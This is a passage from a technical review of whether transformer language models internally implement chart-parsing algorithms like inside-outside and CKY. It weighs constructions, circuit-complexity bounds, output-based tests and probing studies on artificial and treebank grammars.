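The construction handles sentences of up to *L* words and PCFGs in Chomsky normal form. In the first of its two versions, the hidden state at each word has a slot for every nonterminal over every span that begins or ends at that word. At the input, only the slots for one-word spans are filled, with the probabilities of the rules that rewrite each nonterminal as that word. The first layer fills the slots for two-word spans, the second those for three-word spans, and so on up to the whole sentence.

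To compute the inside probability of S over a span, a head at the span's first word reads from its last word. These two states are enough, because every possible left part begins at the first word and every possible right part ends at the last. Attention scores a pair of positions by multiplying their states together through a matrix. Zhao and colleagues put the probabilities of S's rules into this matrix, arranged so that it multiplies only parts that meet at the same cut. The score is then the inside probability itself:

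$$\text{score}=\sum_{S\to B\,C}P(S\to B\,C)\sum_{k}\underbrace{I(B,i,k)}_{\text{at the first word}}\;\underbrace{I(C,k,j)}_{\text{at the last word}}=I(S,i,j).$$

On "abc", the second-layer head for S at "a" reads from "c". The state at "a" contains A over "a" and X over "ab", and the state at "c" contains C over "c" and Y over "bc". X ends at "b" and C starts at "c", so the rule S → X C applies and contributes 0.5. A and Y are also adjacent, but no rule combines them, so they contribute nothing. The network still stores Y at both "b" and "c", even though Y is not part of the parse tree.

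The head must ignore every position at the wrong distance, so the matrix adds a large negative number to the scores of those positions. A ReLU function then replaces negative scores with zero. Real transformers use a softmax instead, which makes a head's weights add up to one. ReLU weights don't have this constraint, so a weight can equal a probability.

The outside pass runs in the second half of the network, from long spans to short ones. One layer between the passes sets the starting values and copies inside probabilities to the neighbouring word, so that the heads at a span's edge can read those of its possible siblings. In total, this version needs 2*L* − 1 layers, four heads per nonterminal in each layer, and (4|N| + 1)*L* numbers in each hidden state.

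The second version stores each inside probability only at the last word of its span and each outside probability only at the first. The head at the last word reads from all the earlier words in the span, each of which is a possible cut. The state at each earlier word contains the left part that ends there, the last word's state contains the matching right part, and attention sums over the cuts. This is the memory read that Allen-Zhu and Li describe. This version needs only one head per nonterminal and about 2|N|*L* numbers per state. In the outside pass, a head has to read words on both sides, which a GPT-type model can't do, and Zhao and colleagues leave such models to future work.

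### Fitting an English grammar into the network

The PCFG that Zhao and colleagues learned from the Penn Treebank has 1,600 nonterminals. For a 25-word sentence, even the second version needs 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per state, whereas BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per state.

Two approximations reduce this. A few nonterminals account for most phrases in the treebank, so the first approximation computes probabilities only for the most frequent phrase-level nonterminals, and outside probabilities only for the 45 most frequent nonterminals that rewrite as single words. The second uses correlations among the nonterminals that remain. One head can compute a weighted sum of several nonterminals' probabilities as easily as a single probability, so 15 heads can compute 15 sums from which the network approximately recovers 20 probabilities. Zhao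 and colleagues fit a separate set of weights for each span length, and accuracy drops if all lengths share one set.

They measured the loss with sentence F1 and perplexity. Sentence F1 compares the predicted spans with those in the treebank, and a score of 100 means perfect agreement. Perplexity measures uncertainty about a single masked word, and lower is better. They computed it on 200 sentences generated from the grammar.

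| Phrase-level nonterminals | Heads per layer | Sentence F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | 78.77 | 50.80 |
| 40 most frequent | 40 | 75.43 | 54.09 |
| 20 most frequent | 20 | 71.91 | 55.16 |
| 20, compressed to 15 sums | 15 | 71.33 | 55.52 |
| 20, compressed to 10 sums | 10 | 65.31 | 57.05 |
| 10 most frequent | 10 | 60.32 | 59.57 |

A baseline that makes every phrase branch to the right scores below 40, so the 15-head network keeps most of the parsing accuracy. Relative to the exact algorithm, its F1 is 9.4% lower and its perplexity 9.3% higher. (The theorem that summarises the result gives 8.6% for perplexity, which is the table's figure for the 20-head network.)

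The 15-head network has 275 + 40*L* numbers per state and 2*L* + 1 layers, or 1,275 numbers and 51 layers for 25 words. The approximations bring the number of heads close to BERT's and the width to within a factor of two, but they don't reduce the depth, and Zhao and colleagues say they do not know how to do so.

The mismatch is worse on the artificial grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li's hard grammars have 16 nonterminals, so the exact construction would need at least 9,600 numbers per state and 599 layers for a string of 300 symbols. Dropping rare nonterminals would save little because each level has only three symbols. A 12-layer GPT-2 therefore can't be running an algorithm that uses a separate layer for each span length on those strings.

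### Why fixed depth is probably not enough in general

Circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the logic circuits that solve them, gives reasons to think that no redesign could remove the dependence on length for every context-free language. Jerad and colleagues summarise the results that apply to transformers.

TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and each gate can count how many of its inputs are true. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate combines only two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The standard conjecture is that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody has proved it.

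A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, which is conjectured to be strictly smaller than NC¹. Some regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognise, are as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer recognised one of these at every input length, every problem in NC¹ would also be in TC⁰ and the conjecture would be false. Exact recognition of all context-free languages at fixed depth would refute it too, because every regular language is context-free. An example closer to parsing is the set of Boolean formulas that evaluate to true, such as "true and (false or true)". This set is an unambiguous context-free language and is also as hard as any problem in NC¹.

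This limit applies only to the hardest languages, and only when strings can be of unlimited length. Fixed-depth transformers can recognise other languages, including balanced brackets of any number of types. The limit also does not rule out a 12-layer model that correctly parses every string of up to 729 symbols.

### Logarithmic depth and scratch space

To handle strings of unlimited length, the network has to grow with the input, and Jerad and colleagues show that slow growth in depth is enough. Their transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly (looping) and has extra blank positions after the input (padding), whose hidden states serve as memory. They prove that for every context-free language there is a transformer that recognises strings of length *n* with *O*(log *n*) loops and *O*(*n*⁶) padding positions. This version mixes causal heads with heads that can look ahead. If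 all heads are causal, the padding bound rises to *O*(*n*⁷).

The sixth power comes from the slashed items the parser uses to halve the tree. Each item consists of a span and a gap, so it has four indices, and there are about *n*⁴ items. An item can be divided at a further span between its span and its gap, which adds two more indices. Each combination of indices gets its own padding position. An item holds if both pieces of at least one of its divisions hold, and the network evaluates this condition for all items at once. For a string in the language, the recursion is only about 2 log₂(2*n*) steps deep.

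Simpler grammars need less memory:

| Grammar | Loops | Padding | Padding for *n* = 20, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log *n* | *n*⁶ | 64,000,000 |
| Unambiguous | log² *n* | *n*³ | 8,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear | log *n* | *n*² | 400 |

"Unambiguous" here means globally unambiguous, as the running example is. The algorithm for this case fills an ordinary CKY chart, including off-tree entries like the Y over "bc". It links each missing entry to one of its possible parts whenever the other part is already in the chart. An entry joins the chart if a chain of these links leads from it to an entry already there, so a single round can add many levels of a lopsided tree. In an unambiguous grammar, at most one chain connects any two entries, so the network can follow all the chains in each round in about log *n* loops. The chart is complete after about log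 *n* rounds. The padding holds the links, each specified by a start, an end and a cut.

In a linear grammar, such as the grammar for palindromes, each rule has at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side. One of the two parts is then always a single word, which is in the chart from the start, so one round is enough.

All three results are about recognition, meaning the network outputs yes or no and computes no probabilities. The proofs assume idealised attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions, and numbers whose precision grows with log *n*.

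Jerad and colleagues then trained transformers to classify strings from several context-free languages, with and without looping and padding. The table gives the best accuracy out of five runs, in percent. "Postfix" formulas put each operator after its operands, and "infix" formulas put it between them.

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* a's followed by *n* b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
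| Brackets, one type | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Brackets, two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, infix | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, postfix | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain, eight points, is on postfix formulas. This fits the theory, since Jerad and colleagues prove that logarithmic looping is enough for these formulas without any padding. But most of the other differences are small enough to be chance, given that each reported result is the best of five runs, and looping alone slightly lowered accuracy on palindromes and infix formulas. The padding grew only linearly with the input, so for palindromes the models had less memory than the construction uses.

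### Grammars of bounded depth

The circuit-complexity limit does not apply to layered grammars, because each generates finitely many strings and a large enough network can memorise any finite language. The open question is how large the network must be. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, note that the number of neurons needed for memorisation grows exponentially. Simulating a finite automaton does not reduce the size, because the automaton must track every combination of unfinished phrases and can need on the order of |N|^*d* states, where *d* is the number of rounds of rewriting from root to words.

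Their own construction for GPT-type models uses *d* transformer layers followed by 5*d* + 7 purely feed-forward layers. For the six rounds in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, it would use 6 transformer layers and 37 feed-forward layers. If every rule has at least two symbols on its right-hand side, a string has at least 2^*d* symbols, so *d* is at most log₂ *n* and the number of layers is again logarithmic in the length of the string.

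Each possible tree shape has its own head in every layer and its own block of *d* numbers in the hidden state. A tree shape is a tree without its labels. It fixes the positions of all phrases, so the heads can find a phrase's children by position alone. In the running grammar, which has two shapes, one head would pair words 1 and 2, as in the tree for "abc", and the other would pair words 2 and 3, as in the tree for "dbc". A feed-forward network looks up which rule has these children on its right-hand side and writes the parent's symbol into the next slot of the block. After *d* layers, the block describes the phrases completed so far. The remaining layers go back down through the grammar, computing which symbol can come next at each level until they reach the words.

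Besides bounded depth, the theorem requires all rules for a given nonterminal to have the same number of symbols on the right, which excludes Parley's grammars as they stand. It also guarantees only that the network keeps the total probability of impossible next words below a chosen error. A model that always put all its probability on a single permitted word would meet this condition, so the theorem is much weaker than the output claim.

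The size of each layer depends on *c*, the number of tree shapes. Each layer has *c* heads, each state has *c* × *d* numbers, and each of the final layers has up to 4*cBM*² neurons, where *B* is the largest number of symbols on the right-hand side of a rule and *M* is the largest number of rules at any level. Three rounds of rewriting in Parley's grammars allow 1,872 shapes, which would need 1,872 heads per layer and 5,616 numbers per state. Six rounds allow about 10⁸⁸ shapes. By comparison, the complete chart for a string of 729 symbols has 266,085 spans.

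Nandakumar and colleagues say their transformers "naturally implement" the bottom-up dynamic program of Allen-Zhu and Li. This description fits a grammar with a single tree shape, where the network handles exponentially many sentences with one set of rules, although parsing then reduces to passing messages along a known tree. When the shape varies, the construction processes each shape separately, in parallel. If the first two words form a phrase in a thousand shapes, the network works out that phrase's label a thousand times, and changing one copy doesn't affect the other 999. The construction therefore lacks the reuse that makes dynamic programming efficient. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on *c* makes their bounds loose for a corpus like the Penn Treebank. They don't show that this dependence is unavoidable, and a network that shares phrases across shapes may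 exist at the same depth.

### From existence to trained weights

Zhao and colleagues started from the doubt that a model with about a dozen heads could parse at all, and largely resolved it with a 15-head network. Such an existence proof needs only one set of weights that works, so it provides little evidence about the weights that training finds. For example, fixed-depth transformers can in theory recognise the bracket languages in Jerad and colleagues' experiments exactly, but the best trained one reached 83% on brackets of two types.

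The sizes in these proofs are upper bounds on what a network needs, so a trained model that is too small for a construction may still contain a chart. The hand-built networks reserve a separate coordinate for each quantity, whereas trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap (superposition). Nandakumar and colleagues leave open how training would compress grammatical information in this way. GPT-2's width is therefore weaker evidence against a full chart than the slot counts suggest.

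A trained model that matches a construction in one respect may not match it in others. Zhao and colleagues concede that a trained model could contain the same marginal probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm computes while using a very different mechanism.

The constructions are more useful as hypotheses, because each predicts something different about a trained model. If a model followed Zhao and colleagues' layout, its early layers would contain short spans and its later layers longer ones, with off-tree entries at the ends of their spans. If it followed Jerad and colleagues' general parser, it would contain slashed items. If it followed Nandakumar and colleagues' design, each head would attend to the same positions whatever the words were, so a head whose attention moves with the phrase boundaries would be evidence that the model does not use that design.

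## Evidence from outputs: does accurate prediction require dynamic programming?

The output claim is the easiest of the four to test. Zhao and colleagues prove that inside-outside is optimal for predicting masked words, but a low loss is not enough to conclude that a model runs the algorithm.

### What the optimality theorem implies

The theorem follows from the form of the training loss. If the hidden word is *w* and the rest of the sentence is *c*, a model that gives *w* the probability *q*(*w* | *c*) incurs a loss of −log *q*(*w* | *c*). Averaged over sentences from the grammar, the loss splits into two parts:

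$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(w\mid c)\right]=H(w\mid c)+\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right].$$

The entropy *H* is the uncertainty that remains even when the grammar is known. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution *q* is from the true distribution *p*, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when *q* equals *p* in every context that occurs. Inside-outside computes *p* exactly, so any other model that reaches the minimum must output the same probabilities in those contexts. The same argument works for next-word prediction if a prefix-probability algorithm replaces inside-outside.

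The theorem constrains only the probabilities. The grammar in the running example generates "abc" and "dbc" equally often, so a model can reach the minimum loss using only the position of the gap. It predicts "a" or "d" with equal probability in first position, "b" in second and "c" in third. These outputs match those of the inside-outside algorithm exactly.

A model that only comes close to the minimum loss is even less constrained. Because loss is averaged over contexts, the model can still predict badly in rare ones, including those where a distant phrase decides the word. Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on 10 million sentences from their English PCFG. With 12 heads per layer, the perplexity on new sentences was 110.6 for one layer, 105.8 for three, 104.6 for six and 106.7 for twelve. A one-layer model cannot repeatedly combine phrases into larger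 ones, yet its perplexity is only about 6% higher than the six-layer model's. Either most words in this grammar depend on little beyond their neighbours, or the deeper models failed to learn the longer-range dependencies.

We could decide between these explanations if we knew the exact algorithm's perplexity on the same task. The perplexity of 50.80 for inside-outside was measured on sentences with one hidden word, but masked-word training usually hides about 15% of the words at once, which makes each word harder to predict. The numbers therefore aren't comparable, and we can't use them to tell how close the trained models are to the optimum.

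### Grammars that make outputs informative

Allen-Zhu and Li needed grammars on which cheap methods would fail. In their example grammar, the lowest nonterminals are called 7, 8 and 9, and the terminals are 1, 2 and 3. Two of the nonterminals have these rules:

- 8 → 3 1 1, 8 → 1 2, 8 → 3 3 1
- 9 → 1 2 1, 9 → 3 3, 9 → 1 1

After "3 3", a 9 may have ended, or an 8 may still need one more symbol. If a 1 follows, it may complete the 8 or begin a new phrase. The same ambiguity recurs at higher levels, where the units being grouped are themselves uncertain. In the Penn Treebank grammar, which Allen-Zhu and Li set aside as too easy, an adverb followed by an adjective implies an adjective phrase, so a parser can identify the phrase immediately.

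The main family, cfg3, has five hard grammars. From easiest to hardest, they are cfg3b, cfg3i, cfg3h, cfg3g and cfg3f. In cfg3b, every nonterminal has two rules, and no rule contains the same symbol twice in a row. cfg3i allows such repeats, and the later grammars add rules until each nonterminal in cfg3f has three or four. All rules for a nonterminal are equally likely. Two easier grammars, with up to 81 symbols at a level, serve as a comparison.

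The hardest grammar generates probably more than 10⁸⁰ different strings, but there are over 10¹⁴⁰ sequences of 300 symbols, so a random sequence is almost never grammatical. This grammar is at the limit of what the small GPT-2 can learn, and much smaller transformers fail on it. Each model had 86 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on freshly generated strings, 4.9 billion symbols in all, so a test string had almost certainly not appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

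### How closely the models match the grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li had models generate strings, either from scratch or from the first 50 symbols of a new string, by sampling from their own probabilities. A dynamic program then checked whether each whole string was grammatical. The test is strict because a single symbol that the grammar rules out makes the whole string ungrammatical. To succeed 90% of the time over 200 symbols, a model can give such symbols only about 0.05% of the probability at each step. Most models usually succeeded. The original GPT-2 design, which numbers positions from the start of the input, learned the two hardest grammars poorly. Versions whose attention uses the distance between positions (relative attention) did better.

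A model could pass this test by repeating a few safe strings, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used the birthday paradox to estimate diversity. A sample of 20,000 strings contains about 200 million pairs. If the model were choosing among far fewer than 200 million equally likely strings, some pairs would match. They compared the sequences of nonterminals at intermediate levels as well as the finished strings, because a model could reuse one higher-level structure and vary only the symbols at the bottom. For cfg3f they estimate at least 4 × 10⁸ distinct sequences four levels below the root, more than the number of parameters in the model. The model is therefore very unlikely to have memorised a small set of patterns.

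The measure closest to the output claim is the KL divergence between the true next-symbol probabilities and the model's, averaged over all positions in 20,000 strings:

| Grammar | Original GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative attention |
|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00008 | 0.00011 |
| cfg3i | 0.00024 | 0.00014 |
| cfg3h | 0.00078 | 0.00023 |
| cfg3g | 0.00450 | 0.00034 |
| cfg3f | 0.00455 | 0.00043 |

These divergences are per symbol, so they add up over a string. A typical cfg3f string has about 250 symbols, which gives a total of 1.1 for the original GPT-2 and 0.11 for the version with relative attention. Because the true distribution puts all its probability on grammatical strings, a total divergence of *D*, measured with natural logarithms, guarantees that the model gives grammatical strings at least e^(−*D*) of its probability. That minimum is about 90% for relative attention and only 32% for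 the original GPT-2.

The average also doesn't show where the errors are. The root has two or three children, so only two or three positions in each string end a phrase of the level just below the root. Suppose a model is perfect everywhere else, but at two positions in 250 it gives a probability of 50% to the only permitted symbol. Its average divergence would be 0.0055, close to the original GPT-2's 0.00455, so GPT-2's score is compatible with serious errors at the top of the tree. The score for relative attention allows only about a tenth as much error, so it is much better evidence that the model tracks structure across the whole string.

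Low divergence is still evidence about outputs. Even a variant with fixed attention, which weights positions without regard to the symbols there, reached a divergence of 0.00112 on cfg3f, lower than the original GPT-2's. Low divergence on these grammars evidently doesn't require attention directed at phrase boundaries.

### Transformers trained to output the parse

Word prediction leaves the parse implicit, but Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, trained BERT-type models to output it, using sentences paired with their trees. For each span, a small classifier takes half of the hidden state at the first word and half of the hidden state at the last word, and outputs either a nonterminal or "not a phrase". The classifier labels each span separately, so if larger phrases are built from smaller ones, that has to happen inside the transformer.

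On treebanks this works well. The comparison is with a strong parser that runs CKY on scores computed by BERT. The table gives F1 on the test sets, using the better of two versions of that parser:

| Treebank | CKY on BERT scores | Separate spans | Separate spans, gradient decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.59 | 95.64 | 95.16 |
| Chinese | 92.13 | 90.54 | 91.25 |
| German | 90.32 | 90.13 | 89.63 |
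| Korean | 88.80 | 89.05 | 88.46 |

The version without CKY is also about twice as fast. Khalighinejad and colleagues don't count this as evidence that the transformer has learned CKY. Human annotators chose the treebank's trees, and a model can learn to imitate their choices without finding the highest-scoring tree under any grammar.

Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore generated random PCFGs, for which the most probable tree is well defined. A variant of CKY finds this tree by replacing the sums in the inside recurrence with maxima, so that each chart entry holds the probability of its best subtree. The grammars had 20 nonterminals and 100, 400 or 800 rules for combining them. Sentences had at most 30 words and averaged 18. To rule out a shortage of data, they kept adding training sentences until accuracy stopped rising, at about 200,000 sentences.

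They measured ambiguity by the conditional entropy of the tree τ given the sentence *x*, estimated from 1,000 samples:

$$\hat H(\tau\mid x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x^{(n)},\tau^{(n)})}{p(x^{(n)})}.$$

The entropy is zero when every sentence has a single tree, as in the running grammar. With natural logarithms, the values for the three random grammars correspond to about 1.4, 54 and 17,000 equally likely trees per sentence. F1 against the tree found by CKY fell as the entropy rose:

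| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Standard transformer | 98.31 | 87.86 | 74.80 |
| Same weights in every layer | 98.61 | 89.89 | 79.91 |
| Same weights, gradient decoding | 99.06 | 91.07 | 81.78 |

Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably do not implement CKY. One objection is that when thousands of trees compete, a tiny numerical error can change which one is most probable. To check this, they compared the trees' probabilities as well as their shapes. On the hardest grammar, the log probability of the standard transformer's trees was 0.45 per rule lower than that of CKY's. A tree for 18 words uses 35 rules, so the total gap is about 16. The predicted tree is therefore millions of times less probable than the best one, so the errors are not near-ties.

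However, much of that gap could come from classifying each span separately. Labels that are plausible individually can form a combination that no rule allows. Khalighinejad and colleagues give each such combination a probability of about one in 100,000 when they score a tree, so about two per sentence could account for the whole gap. Impossible combinations show that the model hasn't found the best tree, but it could still have a chart. Even a model with the exact posterior of every chart entry could produce them, since the most probable label for each span need not belong to the most probable tree.

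Gradient decoding, the proposed remedy, uses a property of CKY. The log probability of the best tree is a sum of weights, one for each part of the tree. Slightly raising the weight of a chart entry raises this log probability by the same amount if the entry is in the best tree and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The derivative is therefore 1 for entries in the best tree and 0 for the others, so computing the gradient is equivalent to finding the parse.

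In their version, the transformer reduces the sentence to a single score by averaging the final hidden states and passing the average through a small network. The program then computes the gradient of this score with respect to each word's hidden state at every layer, averages the gradients over the layers, and gives the result to the span classifier in place of the hidden states. This only loosely resembles CKY, because the score need not be the log probability of the best tree and the classifier still has to turn gradients into labels. A closer copy, with a score computed from a full chart, would need time proportional to the fourth power of the sentence length.

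On the hardest grammar, the complete remedy raises F1 by 7.0 points, but 5.1 of those come from using the same weights in every layer. Reusing weights suits an algorithm that repeats one step, and the looped transformers of Jerad and colleagues use the same idea. Gradient decoding adds the other 1.9 points, and it helps on only one of the four treebanks above. Khalighinejad and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to their own setting and say that another architecture or loss could do much better.

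### Writing out the chart

Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, reported a more literal test in May 2026. They asked language models to write out the complete CYK table for a string, off-tree entries included. The grammar was very simple and the strings were random. Two models from the Qwen family learned the task by fine-tuning on 3,000 strings. Two larger models saw a few worked examples in the prompt, and their test strings had only five to eight symbols. On strings of those lengths the scores were:

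| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | 0.574 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 0.378 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Examples in prompt | 0.258 | 0.355 | 0.299 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Examples in prompt | 0.940 | 0.589 | 0.724 |

Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the model wrote. The F-measure combines the two.

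Zanzotto and colleagues infer that transformer architectures do not capture the algorithmic nature of the task and that the fine-tuned models mostly memorised. Oddly, the fine-tuned models scored higher on the full test set (0.305 and 0.333) than on the short strings alone, even though short strings have smaller tables. Zanzotto and colleagues suspect that the models had linked the beginnings of strings to the beginnings of tables. A recall of 0.4% could also mean that a model had trouble producing a short table, regardless of what it could work out about the string. The gpt-oss-20B result fits their general conclusion poorly, because 94% of the entries the model wrote were correct, though it left out about four in ten.

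The paper's own network, CYKNN, is a recurrent network whose matrix multiplications follow the CYK update. It scored 0.806 on the short strings when it began with the correct grammar in its weights. When it began with random weights, it scored 0.412 on the short strings, below gpt-oss-20B, and 0.290 on the full set, below both Qwen models. Much of its advantage therefore comes from starting with the grammar.

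These scores come from four models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and we can't generalize them to stronger ones. They are also weak evidence of what a model computes while predicting words. A network could use chart entries in its hidden states without being able to write them down as text. And a model that writes a correct table can reread the entries it has already written, so it doesn't need to hold a chart internally.

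### Longer, deeper and damaged strings

CKY applies the same recurrence to spans of any length, so a model that had learned the recurrence in general form should handle strings longer or more deeply nested than any in its training data. The shallow shortcuts that Liu and colleagues studied, by contrast, break down on unfamiliar lengths.

The cfg3 grammars can't be used to test models on deeper trees, because every tree has exactly six rounds of rewriting. String length varies, and half of the cfg3f strings have between 191 and 302 symbols, but the models see this whole range in training. Khalighinejad and colleagues chose not to test longer sentences, partly because their models already struggled at familiar lengths.

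A recursive grammar would allow a cleaner experiment, in which the test sentences are nested more deeply than any in training. Success would be strong evidence that the model had not just memorised tree shapes. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a 12-layer model that handles one level of nesting per layer would run out of layers at the thirteenth level, even if it was really parsing the first twelve.

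Allen-Zhu and Li tested a different departure from the training data. They randomly replaced each symbol in the 50-symbol prefix with 15% probability and checked whether the model's continuation fitted the original prefix. Models trained on clean strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Including damaged strings in the training data raised accuracy to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of damage, provided that the model nearly always chose its most probable symbol. Damaging a tenth of the training strings was enough for this improvement.

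A damaged prefix usually has a prefix probability of zero under the clean grammar, so even an exact parser could not predict what comes next. The clean models' low score is therefore not evidence against dynamic programming. When the training data include errors, the best predictor has to weigh possible corrections of what it has read. The higher scores of the models trained on such data suggest that they learned to do some of this, but we can't tell from the scores how they do it.

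### Why the results differ

The transformers of Allen-Zhu and Li come very close to exact probabilities on highly ambiguous grammars, while those of Khalighinejad and colleagues fail as ambiguity grows. The studies differ in what they ask for and in how the models learn:

| Study | Required output | Exact method | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Masked words | Sum over trees | 10 million sentences |
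| Allen-Zhu and Li | Next symbol | Sum over trees and continuations | 4.9 billion symbols |
| Khalighinejad and colleagues | Best tree | Maximum over trees | About 200,000 sentences with trees |
| Zanzotto and colleagues | Full table as text | CKY without probabilities | 3,000 tables, or a few in the prompt |

Small errors in a model's internal estimates usually change its word probabilities only slightly, because those probabilities are sums over trees, but they can make a completely different tree score highest. A model that approximates the inside algorithm could therefore have a near-zero divergence and a mediocre F1.

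Allen-Zhu and Li designed their grammars to have local ambiguity, which a model has to handle to predict the next symbol because it affects what can follow. The entropy in the other study measures global ambiguity, which a model can often ignore when predicting the next word. Whether "in my pajamas" attaches to "elephant" or to "shot" may make little difference to the next word, but a parser has to pick one. The random grammars are also recursive, so a 30-word sentence can contain phrases nested up to 29 deep, compared with six rounds of rewriting in cfg3.

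The parsing models were trained on 200,000 sentences of 18 words, or 3.6 million words, which is less than a thousandth of the number of symbols in the cfg3 experiments. But they receive a label for every span, 171 for an 18-word sentence, and more data had stopped helping, so quantity alone is an unlikely explanation. The kind of signal may matter more. Khalighinejad and colleagues also trained a BERT-type model on unlabelled sentences from the random grammars before teaching it to parse, and found a modest benefit. Pretraining should have helped more if word prediction had already produced a usable chart. The modest benefit is only weak evidence against a chart, though, because choosing the best tree takes further computation even when all the posteriors are available.

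Measuring both next-word predictions and parse trees on the same grammar would separate these explanations. If a next-word model trained on the 800-rule grammar had near-zero divergence, the low F1 would come from having to produce a single best tree. If its divergence rose with the grammar's entropy, the transformer would be struggling with ambiguity itself, and the good results on cfg3 would be due more to that grammar's fixed levels.

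## Evidence from probes: which parts of the parse can be read from hidden states

Near-perfect word probabilities don't show what a model stores while computing them, but probes test this directly. Researchers have used probes to recover most of the correct parse tree from GPT-type models and a fair part of it from BERT-type models. Almost no research has examined the chart entries outside the correct tree.

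### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the model, runs it on strings with known trees, and records the hidden states. A small classifier then learns to predict a label from those states, such as the nonterminal of the phrase that ends at a given position. The probe's score is its accuracy on new strings. With an artificial grammar, nobody has to label the strings by hand, because the program that generates each string also produces its tree.

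A probe can score highly even if the model does no parsing. In the running example, a probe on the hidden state at "b" could learn to predict whether an X covers the first two words, which is true for "abc" and false for "dbc". The probe would get a perfect score even if the model only carried the first word forward to that state. Researchers therefore also run the probe where no parsing can have happened, either on an untrained network or on layer 0 of the trained model, where each state contains only a word and its position. Zhao and colleagues call the gain over layer 0 the probe's "sensitivity".

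### Phrase labels in GPT-type models

For each position and each level of the grammar, Allen-Zhu and Li try to predict the nonterminal whose phrase contains that position. In a causal model, the hidden state at the position often can't hold the answer, because later words may decide it. Their first probe therefore reads the last-layer states of the whole string. An ordinary linear classifier for 300 positions with 768 numbers each would have 230,400 inputs, and strings vary in length. Allen-Zhu and Li instead combine 16 small linear functions that all positions share:

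$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\,f_r(E_k(x)),\qquad w_{r,i\to k}=\frac{\exp\langle P_{i,r},P_{k,r}\rangle}{\sum_{k'}\exp\langle P_{i,r},P_{k',r}\rangle}.$$

Here *E_k*(*x*) is the hidden state at position *k*, and each *f_r* turns a state into one score per nonterminal. The weight *w* sets how much position *k* contributes to the probe's output for position *i*. The probe computes *w* from vectors *P* that it learns for each position.

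The formula resembles attention, but the weights depend only on the two positions, not on the words. If they depended on the words, the probe could learn to search for phrase boundaries and do part of the parsing itself. With fixed weights, the probe's output is a linear function of the hidden states, so any non-linear step, such as checking that a B and a C are both present, has to happen in the model.

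Allen-Zhu and Li trained the probe for 30,000 steps on batches of 60 new samples. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on cfg3f, the hardest grammar. Level 6 is directly above the terminals and level 2 is directly below the root. DeBERTa is a BERT-type model that they resized to GPT-2's dimensions.

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
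| GPT-2, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network scores surprisingly well, especially at the top and bottom levels. At the bottom, a probe can infer a lot about the label from a few neighbouring symbols, which even random layers mix together. At the top, position alone helps. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example grammar, three of the root's four equally likely rules begin with the same symbol, so a probe that always guessed that symbol for the start of the string would be right 75% of the time. Neither neighbouring symbols nor position helps much at level 4, where phrases are too long to identify from a few neighbours and start at unpredictable places.

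At level 4, the original GPT-2, once trained, makes 90% fewer errors than the untrained network. At level 2, it makes 55% fewer, and the version with relative attention makes 79% fewer. On cfg3h, a slightly easier grammar, the untrained network already reaches 92.8% at level 2, so the trained models' 100% is only about 7 points higher.

It is also unclear how high a perfect parser would score. If some cfg3f strings have more than one tree, even exact inference would sometimes choose a different label from the one used to generate the string. The two variants in the table, and two more with other kinds of attention, all score between 93.5% and 94.2% at level 2. That could be the limit for any parser on this grammar, or the limit of what a linear probe can extract. Scoring the exact algorithm against the same labels would show which it is.

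The row for fixed attention is relevant to how the model finds its labels. This variant can't direct its attention to phrase boundaries, yet its labels are as readable from the hidden states as those of the variant with relative attention.

### Labels at the ends of phrases

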